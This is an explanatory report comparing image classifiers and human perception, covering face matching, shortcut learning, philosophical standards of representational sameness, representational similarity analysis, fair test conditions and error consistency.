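# Do classifiers that match human perceptual performance represent images as humans do?

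## Classifiers, representations and why equal accuracy leaves the question open

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to a category, such as "dog", "teapot" or "same person as in the other photograph". Nearly all current classifiers are artificial neural networks, which learn to sort pictures by training on examples rather than by following rules that someone wrote. On several tasks, these networks name objects or match faces about as accurately as people do, and sometimes more accurately. These results describe performance, meaning how often, and on which images, a system gives the right answer. Performance is distinct from representation, which is the internal state that encodes an image and on which the system's answer depends. The question is whether a classifier that matches people in performance also represents images as they do.

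Face matching is one task on which a network has matched human performance. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (Phillips, Jeckeln and colleagues, 2025) compared 73 people with a face recognition network on 84 pairs of photographs, half showing the same person and half showing two different people. The participants included 27 forensic face examiners, who compare faces professionally, and 32 university students. Each person rated every pair on a five-point scale from "sure they are the same" to "sure they are different". The network produces no such rating, so the researchers used the distance between its internal encodings of the two photographs instead. They scored each person and the network by the probability that a randomly chosen same-person pair gets a higher similarity score than a randomly chosen different-person pair. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The network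 scored 0.947, and most of the people scored lower. The network's design dates from 2015, so the result doesn't measure what machines can do today.

Suppose that one of the examiners scored 0.947, the same as the network. She may have compared the ears, the hairline and a mole on the chin, while the network's answer came from a single number. Their equal scores are compatible with the same encoding of faces and with very different ones. Combining their ratings doesn't settle the question either. When Phillips and colleagues averaged each person's ratings with the network's, mean accuracy rose to 0.962, which suggests that the person and the network tend to make mistakes on different pairs of faces. But averaging the ratings of well-chosen pairs of people also improved accuracy, to 0.973. Since two people also make different errors, the gain from adding the network's ratings does not show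 that it encodes faces differently from humans.

### From pixels to embeddings

A network is a stack of layers, each made up of many simple units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the sum. *Qualitative similarities and differences in visual object representations* (Jacob, Pramod and colleagues, 2021) compares a typical older network, VGG-16, with human perception. VGG-16 takes in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. In the first layers, each unit receives input from a patch of only 3 by 3 pixels. Between layers, one operation replaces negative values with zero and another keeps only the largest value in each 2-by-2 window, so units in later layers cover more of the picture with less detail about position. In the last few layers, each unit receives input from every unit in the layer before.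 The network outputs 1,000 scores, one per category, and the category with the highest score is its classification of the picture.

The weights begin as random numbers. During training, a program measures how far the network's output is from the desired output, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this many times. VGG-16's training examples came from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million hand-labelled pictures. Most research uses a subset with 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories, about 90 of which are kinds of dog. Claims that a network recognises objects as well as people do have often meant only that it matches them on this subset.

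Each picture fed to the network produces an activation in every unit. The list of activations in one layer is that layer's embedding of the picture. Jacob and colleagues recorded 37 embeddings per image, one for each stage of processing. The activations can be treated as coordinates, which makes an embedding a point in a space with as many dimensions as the layer has units. A layer represents two pictures as similar when their points lie close together.

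"Close" can mean more than one thing. Euclidean distance is the ordinary straight-line distance. For embeddings *a* and *b*, it is the square root of the sum of (*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ)² over all units *i*. Cosine distance ignores how long the two lists are, in the geometric sense, and depends only on the angle between them:

cosine distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where *a* · *b* is the sum of the products *a*ᵢ*b*ᵢ and |*a*| is the distance of *a* from the origin.

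The choice of distance measure can change which of two pictures counts as closer to a third. Take a layer with two units and three pictures with embeddings A = (1, 2), B = (2, 4) and C = (2, 1). By Euclidean distance, C is closer to A, at 1.41 against 2.24 for B. By cosine distance, B is closer, at 0 against 0.2 for C, because B lies in the same direction as A. Phillips and colleagues used a third measure, the sum of the absolute differences. Jacob and colleagues report Euclidean distances and found similar results with other measures, but this needs to be checked in each case.

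### Kinds of network and kinds of training

VGG-16 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same small filters at every position in an image and combines local patterns into larger ones. The vision transformer, introduced by Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cuts the image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, so any patch can affect how any other is processed from the first layer on. A generative model learns to produce images, and researchers can use it as a classifier by testing which label best accounts for an image. A vision-language model takes images and text and produces text, so it can name an object or respond to a question about it.

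Training method is at least partly independent of architecture. In supervised training, each picture comes with the correct label. Self-supervised training uses no labels and takes its target from the picture itself. For instance, the network has to give two crops of one photograph similar embeddings, or fill in a hidden part. Language-aligned training uses pictures with captions and adjusts the weights until a picture's embedding is close to that of its own caption and far from those of other captions. OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known model trained this way. Because of these differences, a finding about a supervised convolutional network may not carry over to a language-aligned transformer.

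### Two cues that always agree

Two classifiers can both achieve perfect scores while relying on different features. Suppose that every cat in a set of training images has a cat's outline and striped fur, and every dog has a dog's outline and spotted fur. One classifier uses only the outline, and the other uses only the fur. Both correctly classify 100 test images with the same pairings of outline and fur. They are then tested on ten images of cat outlines filled with spotted fur and ten of dog outlines filled with striped fur. They disagree on all 20, because the outline matches one animal and the fur matches the other.

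Their embeddings differ accordingly. The outline classifier maps a striped cat and a spotted cat of the same shape to the same point, while the fur classifier places them as far apart as a cat and a dog.

These are two of four possible rules that classify ordinary images perfectly. Two cues with two values each give four kinds of image, and the training images include only two of them. There are four rules because each of the other two kinds could get either answer.

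| The classifier answers "cat" when | Ordinary images correct (of 100) | Cat outline, spotted fur | Dog outline, striped fur | Conflict images correct by outline (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the outline is a cat's | 100 | cat | dog | 20 |
| the fur is striped | 100 | dog | cat | 0 |
| both cues indicate a cat | 100 | dog | dog | 10 |
| either cue indicates a cat | 100 | cat | cat | 10 |

The classifiers in the bottom two rows have equal scores on the ordinary images and on the conflict images, but they give opposite answers on all 20 conflict images. Even with a harder test set, finding such differences requires comparing individual answers as well as total scores.

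The number of rules that fit the training images also grows very fast with the number of cues. Three cues that always agree in training leave six kinds of image undetermined, so 64 rules fit. With five cues, there are 30 undetermined kinds and more than a billion rules. Photographs contain far more than five regularities. A network's design and the way it learns make some rules more likely than others, but the favoured rule need not be the one a person would pick.

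In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a very simple network to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A person would sort the images by shape, but one could also sort them by location or, because the moons were smaller, by counting white pixels. All three rules succeed on new images of the same sort, so accuracy on those images can't show which rule the network learned. The network had learned location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the researchers moved the shapes. By then, researchers had already tested full-sized networks and people on images in which outline and texture conflicted.

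### Different routes to the same answers

Two systems can be equally accurate on the same images and still process them differently. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) makes this point about object recognition, where people and the convolutional networks of the time both scored about 0.96 on unaltered ImageNet pictures. Equal accuracy is especially weak evidence of similar processing when scores are this close to the ceiling, because there are few errors left to compare. Even complete agreement in behaviour would not show that two systems use the same procedure. The paper gives the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which return the same output for every possible list but sort it in different ways.

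Neural networks can produce identical output from different internal representations, as Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) show in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*. They studied small networks that take a pixel's coordinates as input and return its colour, so a network's entire behaviour is the picture it draws when run over all the pixels. One network, which draws a skull, had evolved in an open-ended search. The researchers trained a second by the standard method to draw the same skull. Each internal unit's activations also form a picture, so they could compare the two networks unit by unit. The evolved network came close to handling each regularity of the image once, in one place, while the trained network handled each regularity in scattered, overlapping fragments. These networks draw images rather than classify them, and it remains a hypothesis that large models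 contain the same disorder.

The mathematics is simplest in linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) analyses how the weights and hidden-layer embeddings of these networks can change continuously while the output stays the same. For example, two images with the embeddings (1, 1) and (1, −1) in a two-unit layer are at right angles, so their cosine distance is 1. Multiplying every weight into the first unit by 10 and dividing every weight out of it by 10 leaves all the outputs unchanged, but the embeddings become (10, 1) and (10, −1), and their cosine distance falls to about 0.02. The example is also a reason for caution about large differences in internal distances, since they may not affect any answer, and which differences should count is as much a philosophical question as a technical one.

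Networks trained in the ordinary way can reach equal accuracy and still differ internally. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 networks to report whether the number of ones in a string of binary digits was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the activations of chosen units with those produced by a different string, and checked whether the network's answer changed to match that string. The smallest set of units that reliably carried the answer had two members in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one. The task is not visual, but the method could also be used on image classifiers.

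*Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (Mutlu, 2026) provides the closest parallel for images, using pairs of small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits. The two networks in each pair started from identical weights. One learned the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, the other learned them in the reverse order, and both then received the same further training on all ten. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two accuracies were within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but an index of mismatch between the embeddings, which is zero for perfect agreement, still averaged 0.139. In a longer run with five pairs, the index was 0.190 after 50,000 steps of shared training. The networks also gave different answers to about 3% of the images, which is about the most possible for two networks that are each about 98.5% accurate.

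In Mutlu's experiments, however, new classifiers fitted to the frozen embeddings with 500 labelled examples per digit did almost equally well on both networks in a pair. Both networks had kept the information needed to tell the digits apart but had arranged it differently. This evidence comes from one preprint on very small networks, and researchers disagree about whether larger networks on harder tasks tend towards a common arrangement.

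People also differ from one another. *Forensic facial examiners versus super-recognizers* (Hahn, Tang and colleagues, 2022) compared trained examiners with people who have an exceptional natural gift for faces. Both groups were highly accurate, but the examiners used the whole of a seven-point scale, while the super-recognizers' judgments clustered at the confident ends. The examiners also agreed with one another more. Use of a rating scale is only indirect evidence about representation, but any comparison of a network with "people" has to allow for such differences. People still have much in common. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), people's errors on distorted images agreed more with other people's errors than with those of almost any model.

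Going beyond accuracy requires deciding what would count as representing an image in the same way, and then testing people and networks under comparable conditions. The tests in this report begin with errors on single images, followed by inverted faces, faces with altered parts and spacing, and objects with conflicting textures or rearranged pieces. The report then covers comparisons of internal distances, and then images designed to separate models from people. The remaining sections discuss the dispute over whether demanding tasks force a common representation, the illusions and clinical vision tests that researchers have given to vision-language models, and what any match would imply about understanding.

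## What it would mean to represent something in the same way

A claim that a network sees faces "as people do" could mean that it gives the same answers, that it reaches them by the same steps, or that its internal states encode the same things. Each of these claims needs different evidence. The face-matching network in Phillips and colleagues' study meets the weakest standard, which is matching human accuracy. A stricter standard would require it to give the same answer as a person on every possible pair of photographs.

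### The same answers to everything

The best-known standard based on answers alone comes from the mathematician Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing began with the question "Can machines think?" He thought it absurd to settle this by surveying how people ordinarily use the words, and replaced it with a question about behaviour. In the Turing test, a human judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person in separate rooms. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. In a version for faces, the judge would choose pairs of faces and see how similar an examiner and a network rated them.

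In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that even perfect behaviour is not enough for intelligence. He first revised the Turing test to remove the human judge, because human judges are unreliable. Joseph Weizenbaum's 200-line program imitated a psychiatrist by picking out words such as "father" and returning stock replies, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. In Block's version of the test, a system is intelligent if it has the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He used the word "capacity" because a person who is paralysed or feigning stupidity is still intelligent, so a system can be more competent than a test lets it show.

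Block then argued that this capacity is still not sufficient for intelligence:

1. A person can type only a finite number of different strings of sentences in an hour.
2. Some of these strings are conversations in which all of one party's replies make sense. A large and clever team with enough time could list them.
3. A machine stores the list. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types that conversation's second sentence. After the next remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.
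4. The machine has a sensible reply to anything that anyone could type, so it has the capacity that the definition requires.
5. The machine only looks up replies that its programmers thought of. In Block's words, it "has the intelligence of a toaster".
6. The capacity is therefore not sufficient, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. Block calls this view psychologism.

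The argument depends mostly on its fifth step. A critic could object that Block has simply redefined "intelligent". Block answers with the case of Jones, who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Jones plays brilliantly, but nobody who learned of his method would take the games as evidence of his intelligence. The ordinary concept of intelligence therefore already allows that performance can mislead.

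Block extends the argument from text to vision by imagining Martians whose eyes pass on a series of pictures made of black and white dots. There are finitely many such pictures, so programmers could in principle list them too. There are 2^10,000, or about 10^3,010, possible pictures of 100 by 100 dots. A table with one examiner's answer to every pair of these pictures would have more than 10^6,000 entries. Its answers would all match hers, but nothing in the table would correspond to a nose or a chin.

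Nobody could build such a table, and Block considers this objection at length. He estimates that an hour's conversation contains about 100 sentences. If there are 10^15 meaningful sentences to choose from at each turn, there are 10^1,500 possible strings, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that he is attacking a claim about the concept of intelligence, which a single logically possible counterexample is enough to refute. Offering the definition as a law of human psychology instead would not help his opponents, because the laws that rule out the machine belong to physics, and a world with different physics could contain both the machine and people whose psychology is just like ours. Adding a condition that an intelligent system must avoid this explosive growth would concede his point, because that condition concerns internal processing.

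This reply works against a definition, but it does much less to weaken behaviour as evidence about real classifiers. No real network can store a table of that size, so a network that correctly matches photographs it has never received must be doing something other than looking up a stored answer. Its answers don't show which of many more compact procedures it uses.

Block also denies that unusual processing makes a system unintelligent. He imagines that humans trade, publish and watch films with Martians for years before psychologists discover that Martian minds work very differently from ours. Block says it would be "crude human chauvinism" to conclude that the Martians were never intelligent. Psychologism rules out some kinds of processing, such as the table's, but does not require all intelligent systems to use the same kind. A network could therefore genuinely recognise faces and still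 encode them quite differently from how people do.

### The same procedure

The vision scientist David Marr distinguished three levels for describing an information-processing system. The computational level specifies what the system computes and why. In face matching, the system takes two photographs and judges whether they show the same person. The algorithmic level specifies how the system encodes its input and the steps it takes to reach an answer. The implementational level specifies the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as neurons or computer chips. Allen Newell, Zenon Pylyshyn and John Anderson offered parallel schemes, as Varma (2014) notes in *The subjective meaning of cognitive architecture*. A person and a face-matching network compute roughly the same function using different physical parts. Whether they represent faces in the same way is a question about the algorithmic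 level.

Pylyshyn's *Computation and cognition* (1980) starts from the idea that people and computers are both physical systems whose behaviour follows rules that act on symbolic representations. If so, it makes sense to ask whether a program and a person follow the same rules. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same output for every input. They are strongly equivalent if they also arrive at it by the same procedure. Whether neural networks contain anything like symbols is open to dispute, but the distinction also applies to procedures that work on lists of numbers.

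Suppose a system encodes each face as a list of eight features and answers "same" only if all eight match. One procedure compares the features in order and stops at the first mismatch. Another compares all eight, one at a time, before it answers. Both give the same answer to every pair. But if each comparison takes 50 milliseconds, their response times differ, and both differ from those of a procedure that compares all the features at once.

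| Procedure (times in milliseconds) | Faces differ in the first feature | Faces differ only in the last feature | Identical faces | Identical faces, 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, stops at a mismatch | 50 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| One at a time, always to the end | 400 | 400 | 400 | 800 |
| All at once | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

Errors would not distinguish these three procedures. If each comparison has the same small chance of going wrong, all three make errors equally often on any given pair, because each answers "same" exactly when no comparison finds a mismatch. Errors are more informative when different procedures produce different wrong answers. For example, someone who works out 47 × 6 by adding 47 six times may lose count and get 235 or 329, while someone who multiplies digit by digit may forget to carry the 4 and get 242.

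Response times are also harder to interpret than the table suggests. Many psychological models contain no parameter for time, and the role of reaction times in psychological theory remains controversial, according to *Place of Time in Cognition* (2020). The table depends on the assumption that comparing two features is a basic operation with a fixed duration. Psychologists build explanations from such basic operations, which together form what *Using Functional Analysis to Explain Cognition* calls the system's architecture. If the architecture is unknown, a slow response could reflect many quick steps or a few slow ones.

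*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* makes the stronger claim that cognitive scientists cannot use the kinds of evidence available to them, including processing times and verbal reports, to decide between computational models unless each type of state in the model corresponds to a type of brain state. If a brain made the same comparison by a fast process on one occasion and a slow process on another, its response times would be a poor guide to how many comparisons it had made. On this view, researchers have to study procedures and the brain together.

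The face-matching network's procedure is easy to establish. The network performs the same number of operations on every pair, so it takes as long over an easy pair as over a hard one. If an examiner takes longer over hard pairs, either the two procedures differ or the network corresponds to only a part of hers, such as a first impression. To show strong equivalence, a researcher would need evidence that accuracy scores don't provide about which features the examiner encodes, in what order she compares them and when she stops.

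### The same content

Someone comparing two systems may care less about their processing steps than about what their encodings stand for. The philosopher Paul Churchland proposed that a concept is a position or region in a network's activation space, and that two networks share a concept when it holds a similar position in both. His example is a space of faces, which Fodor and Lepore (1999) discuss in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*. Each dimension corresponds to a property, such as nose width, and a face's position on it is the extent to which the system represents the face as having that property. Faces that look alike lie close together. Churchland drew the space with three dimensions but thought the human one probably had at least twenty.

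The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore had first objected to this idea in 1992, arguing that positions are comparable only in spaces with the same dimensions and that two minds are unlikely to have the same ones. In one of their examples, two people have the same concept of Nebraska except that one also thinks of it as about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, a city the other has never heard of. One person's space has a dimension that the other's lacks, so Churchland's proposal doesn't define the distance between their concepts. Similarly, an examiner might encode the shape of the ears while a network does not. Having the same number of dimensions wouldn't solve the problem, because a given dimension might stand for nose width in one system and the person's weight in the other. To compare the spaces, one would first have to know which dimensions mean the same thing, but the proposal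 was supposed to explain sameness of meaning.

*How Can I Know What You Think?* (Laakso and Cottrell, 1998) proposed a way to compare two networks without matching their dimensions. A researcher presents the same *m* stimuli to both networks and calculates the Euclidean distance between every two embeddings within each network. This gives two lists of *m*(*m* − 1)/2 distances, which the researcher then correlates. The correlation is 1 if the distances in the two networks rise and fall in exact step, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

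For example, a network with two units might encode three faces as (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 4), and a network with three units might encode the same faces as (1, 1, 1), (1, 1, 7) and (1, 9, 1). The distances between the faces are 3, 4 and 5 in the first network and 6, 8 and 10 in the second. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, despite the different numbers of units and the different scales. Shifting, rotating or reflecting either space would not change the correlation.

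Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that learned to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. Some networks received measurements of each sample's light as decimals, some as binary digits and some as patterns of graded activity over groups of five units. A fourth group received only the sample's serial number, which carried some information about colour because the samples were in colour order. They likened the four formats to the sensory systems of different species. They trained five networks per format and compared distances in the hidden layer, which lies between input and output. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same format, above 0.8 across the three formats based on light measurements, and somewhat lower between those networks and the serial-number networks.

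Some of this agreement may have come from the inputs, since two of the formats had a correlation of nearly 1 before any training. A second experiment had more mixed results. Networks with three to ten hidden units, all using the same format, had an average correlation of 0.93 with one another but only about 0.2 to 0.3 with their own inputs, so they had clearly done more than copy those inputs. But the correlation between networks that used light measurements and networks that used serial numbers was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell attribute this to shorter training. Even so, training on the same five colour categories was not enough to give both kinds of network the same geometry.

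Churchland welcomed the method as a decisive answer to the objection, but Fodor and Lepore replied in 1999 that it answered a different question. The method compares spaces whose dimensions are units, while their challenge concerned dimensions that stand for properties. Suppose two people place rocks at the same point for hardness, colour and weight, but one also has a dimension for how animate things are, and believes that rocks are much more animate than turtles. Fodor and Lepore doubt that these two people have similar concepts of a rock, even though they agree perfectly on the dimensions they share.

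Matching distances can also have different causes. In the three-face example, the second face might have both a wider nose and darker skin than the first. The distance between them could then reflect the nose in one network and the skin in the other. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues report in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* that distance-based comparisons of primate vision with deep networks have produced contradictory findings.

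Fodor and Lepore are right that a match in distances doesn't establish a match in meaning, though it is evidence that the same faces lie close together in both systems. To support a claim about content, a researcher would also have to find out what each system's states respond to, for instance by changing only the width of the nose in a photograph and measuring how the embedding moves. Fodor and Lepore don't object to the idea that causal links with the world fix what a dimension stands for. But they ask why, if causal links can do this for dimensions, they can't do it for every concept, which would make positions in the space unnecessary for explaining meaning. Whether such links are enough to give a program's states any meaning is a further dispute, associated with the philosopher John Searle.

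Even the narrower claim would need much more data than the face-matching study collected. If no photograph appears twice, the study's 84 pairs contain 168 photographs. There is a distance between every two of those photographs, which makes 14,028 distances, but the people in the study rated only 84 pairs.

### How close a match has to be

Anyone who claims that two systems represent something in the same way has to specify the level of description and how much difference is tolerated at that level. No two brains have the same neurons with the same connections, so a standard that required this would imply that no two people represent a face in the same way. Under a coarse enough description, everything that can match faces counts as the same. A coarse standard therefore risks what Block, in *Troubles with Functionalism*, calls "liberalism", the mistake of ascribing mental properties to things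 that lack them. A fine standard risks "chauvinism", the mistake of denying mental properties to things that have them, which Block illustrates with Martians who differ from us physically.

Even a single embedding can be compared at more than one level. *Representational geometry* (2013) distinguishes what information is present, what information is explicit (meaning a simple linear readout can recover it), and how the items are arranged relative to one another. Two classes of stimuli can be distinguishable under many different arrangements. Mutlu's paired digit networks, for instance, held the same information but arranged it differently.

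The tolerance can't be a single number chosen in advance, because similarity is always similarity in some respect. Fodor and Lepore point out that a landscape with a tiger in it may be very similar to the same landscape without one. Likewise, the 42 same-person pairs in the face-matching study account for only 0.3% of the 14,028 distances. If a network's other distances all matched people's, but it placed the two photographs in each of those pairs no closer together than photographs of different people, the overall correlation could still be close to 1, even though the network would be useless for matching faces.

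A better guide is how much people differ from one another. In Laakso and Cottrell's second experiment, networks that received the same kind of input had an average correlation of about 0.93, so a correlation of 0.3 with networks that received the other kind is well outside the normal variation within a "species". The gap in their first experiment, between correlations above 0.87 and correlations above 0.8, is much weaker evidence of a difference. For faces, a researcher could measure how well one person's similarity judgments predict another's, then check whether the network's distances predict people's judgments equally well. The answer will depend on which people the network is compared with. Hahn and colleagues' trained examiners agreed with one another more than their super-recognizers did, so a network might fall outside the examiners' range but inside the super-recognizers'.

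A useful standard is one that two people would generally meet but an accurate classifier could fail. Equal accuracy is too weak, because every accurate classifier meets it, and an identical set of neurons is too strict, because no two people have one. Several standards between these extremes can be tested, including whether people and the classifier make errors on the same pairs of faces, whether turning or altering a face affects them similarly, and whether the distances between faces follow a similar pattern in both. The ratings in the face-matching study are enough to compare errors, but the other tests need altered photographs or judgments of many more pairs.

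## Setting up a fair comparison and comparing errors image by image

Before counting errors, a researcher has to decide how long people may look at each picture, which answers they may give and how much detail the network receives. These choices can make two systems perform differently even when they encode images in the same way, or hide a real difference in how they encode them. Psychologists who compare adults with infants or animals have long had the same problem, and Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, recommends using their solution when comparing people with machines.

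### Competence and performance

Competence is a system's underlying knowledge or capacity, and performance is what the system does when tested. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction, which helps explain why fluent speakers make mistakes. Someone who says "I swimmed yesterday" usually knows the past tense of "swim" and has made a slip, whereas someone who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin may not know the language.

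Infants drop their favourite toys as if they didn't know that unsupported objects fall, but they also have poor control of their hands. Researchers therefore showed them puppet shows in which an object either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, and the infants stared longer at the floating one. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers never learn to speak, but they also lack the right vocal tract, so researchers taught one chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, to sign. He learned some words and short phrases but never acquired the grammar. The infants differed less from adults once the test didn't require hand control, whereas Nim still differed from humans when he didn't have to speak. His failure to acquire grammar is therefore much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language than their failure to speak is.

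Firestone mostly discusses failures that make a machine look less like a person than it is. A test can also make the two look more alike than they are, for example if it is so easy that everyone scores close to 100%, or if the pictures disappear so quickly that people have to guess.

The distinction can easily be abused, since a network's defenders could explain away any failure by saying that the test concealed its competence. To support that explanation, they need to name the obstacle and repeat the test without it. If the network still fails, Firestone accepts that an even more accommodating test might reveal the missing ability, but each failed attempt leaves fewer other explanations for the failure.

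### Three ways to match the conditions

Firestone's first recommendation is to give machines human limitations. Human vision is sharp only at the centre of gaze, while a network receives every pixel of the image. This difference matters for adversarial images, which contain changes that alter a network's label but are too small for people to notice. When researchers put a model of the retina in front of several networks, the changes needed to switch the label from "cat" to "dog" became large enough that people who saw the pictures briefly also answered "dog".

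The second is to give people the limitations of machines. A network trained on ImageNet has to choose one of its 1,000 labels, even for a meaningless pattern of bars. It might answer "crossword puzzle", whereas a person would describe the bars. In an experiment by Zhou and Firestone, people had to choose from a short list of such labels, and they picked the network's label more often than chance. This makes the network's answer less bizarre, but it is weak evidence of a shared representation, because many ways of encoding the pattern could make "crossword puzzle" a better fit than "bagel".

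Sometimes the same test would be unfair to one side, so Firestone's third recommendation is to adapt the task to each species. Psychologists who compare how rats and human adults learn from rewards, for example, use different rewards for each. Ullman and colleagues had found that people can recognise an aeroplane from a small patch showing the cockpit and a wheel, but that their accuracy collapses if the patch gets slightly smaller. Networks' accuracy on the same patches declined gradually. Ullman and colleagues concluded that only people rely on discrete features, but they had found the patches by testing people. When Funke and colleagues, in *The notorious difficulty of comparing human and machine perception* (2020), searched instead for the smallest patches that a network could recognise, the network's accuracy dropped just as sharply once those patches were made slightly smaller.

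Firestone thinks the sharp drop that people and networks share matters more than the remaining difference, which is that they need different patches. That may be right for a claim about how recognition works in general. But the choice of patch is central to the claim that a network represents an aeroplane as people do, because it indicates which features the answer depends on.

One difference between people and networks remained after all three kinds of adjustment. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks on simple line drawings. The networks learned to detect whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other, but stayed at or near chance when the task was to tell whether two shapes were the same. On one of these problems, people needed about six examples, while the best network was still not significantly above chance after a million. Blurry eyesight can't explain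 why people did better, people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, and nobody had tailored the drawings to people. The finding applies to the networks of 2018. By 2020, as Firestone notes, Funke and colleagues had a network that could solve such problems, although only by inefficient brute force.

### Comparing machines with real people

A comparison can also go wrong when researchers score animals or machines against an inflated idea of human ability, a habit that Buckner (2021) calls "anthropofabulation" in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*. He examines four common reasons for thinking that deep networks are unlike human minds: they need too much training data, small changes to an image mislead them, nobody can interpret them, and they learn to collect rewards without solving the intended problem. He replies that people's decisions are opaque too, that people are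 also notorious for chasing rewards in unintended ways, and that human learning involves more examples than people usually assume.

The reply about data is harder to accept in some cases than in others. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, played more than 100 million games against versions of itself. Lee can't have played more than 50,000 in his life, so AlphaGo played at least 2,000 times as many, and a more generous count of human experience may not close that gap. Buckner claims only that these four arguments don't show that networks and minds are unalike, not that he has shown they are alike.

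The best protection against an inflated standard is to measure what people do. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) describes a test of people and 19 vision-language models under matched conditions. In June 2026, the best models were about as good as adults in their twenties and thirties at telling generated portraits from real ones. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 exceeded the young adults' average. But the models' response biases, or tendencies to favour one answer whatever the picture, reached extremes that no group of people showed. If two observers each judge 50 real and 50 generated portraits, both can be 80% accurate even if only one is biased. The unbiased observer might correctly classify 40 of each kind, while the biased one answers "generated" 70 times and gets all 50 generated portraits right but only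 30 of the real ones.

### Objects in unusual poses

Viewing time can change the result of a comparison. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024) rendered 3D models of 51 objects, each upright and in 180 random rotations. For each object, they selected one rotated view that EfficientNet, a strong network, named correctly and, for 45 of the objects, another that it got wrong. Together with the upright views, this gave 147 pictures, all without backgrounds. For each picture, the observer chose between the correct label and a wrong one that EfficientNet had rated highly.

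Twelve people saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and another twelve for 150 milliseconds. Then half a second of flickering noise interrupted further processing before the two labels appeared. Everyone later repeated the test without a time limit and took about two seconds per picture.

| Observer | Upright objects | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
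| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five image-only networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |

A test with only upright objects would have shown almost no difference between people and the image-only networks. On rotated objects, people outperformed these networks by 32 percentage points when given unlimited time, but by less than 3 points when given 40 milliseconds.

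The fair viewing time depends on the claim being tested. Earlier studies suggest that for roughly the first 80 milliseconds, signals in the visual system travel mainly forward, from early areas to later ones, and that feedback becomes important after that. The image-only networks make only a forward pass, so extra time doesn't help them. Researchers who propose such a network as a model of the first moments of human vision should compare it with people who see each image for 40 milliseconds. To support a claim that the network recognises objects as people do in everyday life, they must compare it with people who have time to look again.

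The choice of pictures also put the networks at a disadvantage. The five image-only networks averaged 80.0% on the rotated views that EfficientNet had classified correctly and 54.2% on those it had got wrong, while people did about equally well on both. Even on the easier set, the best of the five reached only 82%, against nearly 100% for people with no time limit. People could also reconsider what they had seen in light of the two labels. The image-only networks scored all their categories in advance, and Ollikka and colleagues compared the scores for those two labels. The vision-language models received the labels together with the picture, which may have helped them. Gemini scored close to people, so even in 2024 not all AI systems had this weakness.

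When people saw rotated objects for 40 milliseconds, they were about as accurate as the image-only networks but made mistakes on different images. All the networks mistook a rotated stretcher for a matchstick, while most people identified it correctly. The networks easily recognized jellyfish, which people confused with lampshades. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that people who see an image only briefly rely on an object's overall structure, while networks rely on its details. They base this interpretation on looking through examples, and they acknowledge that testing it would require changing texture and structure independently. A measure called error consistency gives firmer support to the finding that the errors differ.

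### Measuring whether two observers make the same errors

Error consistency treats two observers as agreeing on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Some agreement is inevitable. If their accuracies are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors are unrelated, the expected agreement is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂). The measure, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond this level as a share of the maximum possible excess:

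κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two observers each name 80% of 200 images correctly. By chance, they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the images. If they agree in this sense on 75%, then κ = (0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.22. Each observer makes 40 errors, and 15 of these fall on the same images, compared with 8 expected by chance. κ would be 1 if all 40 errors fell on the same images, and 0 if only 8 did.

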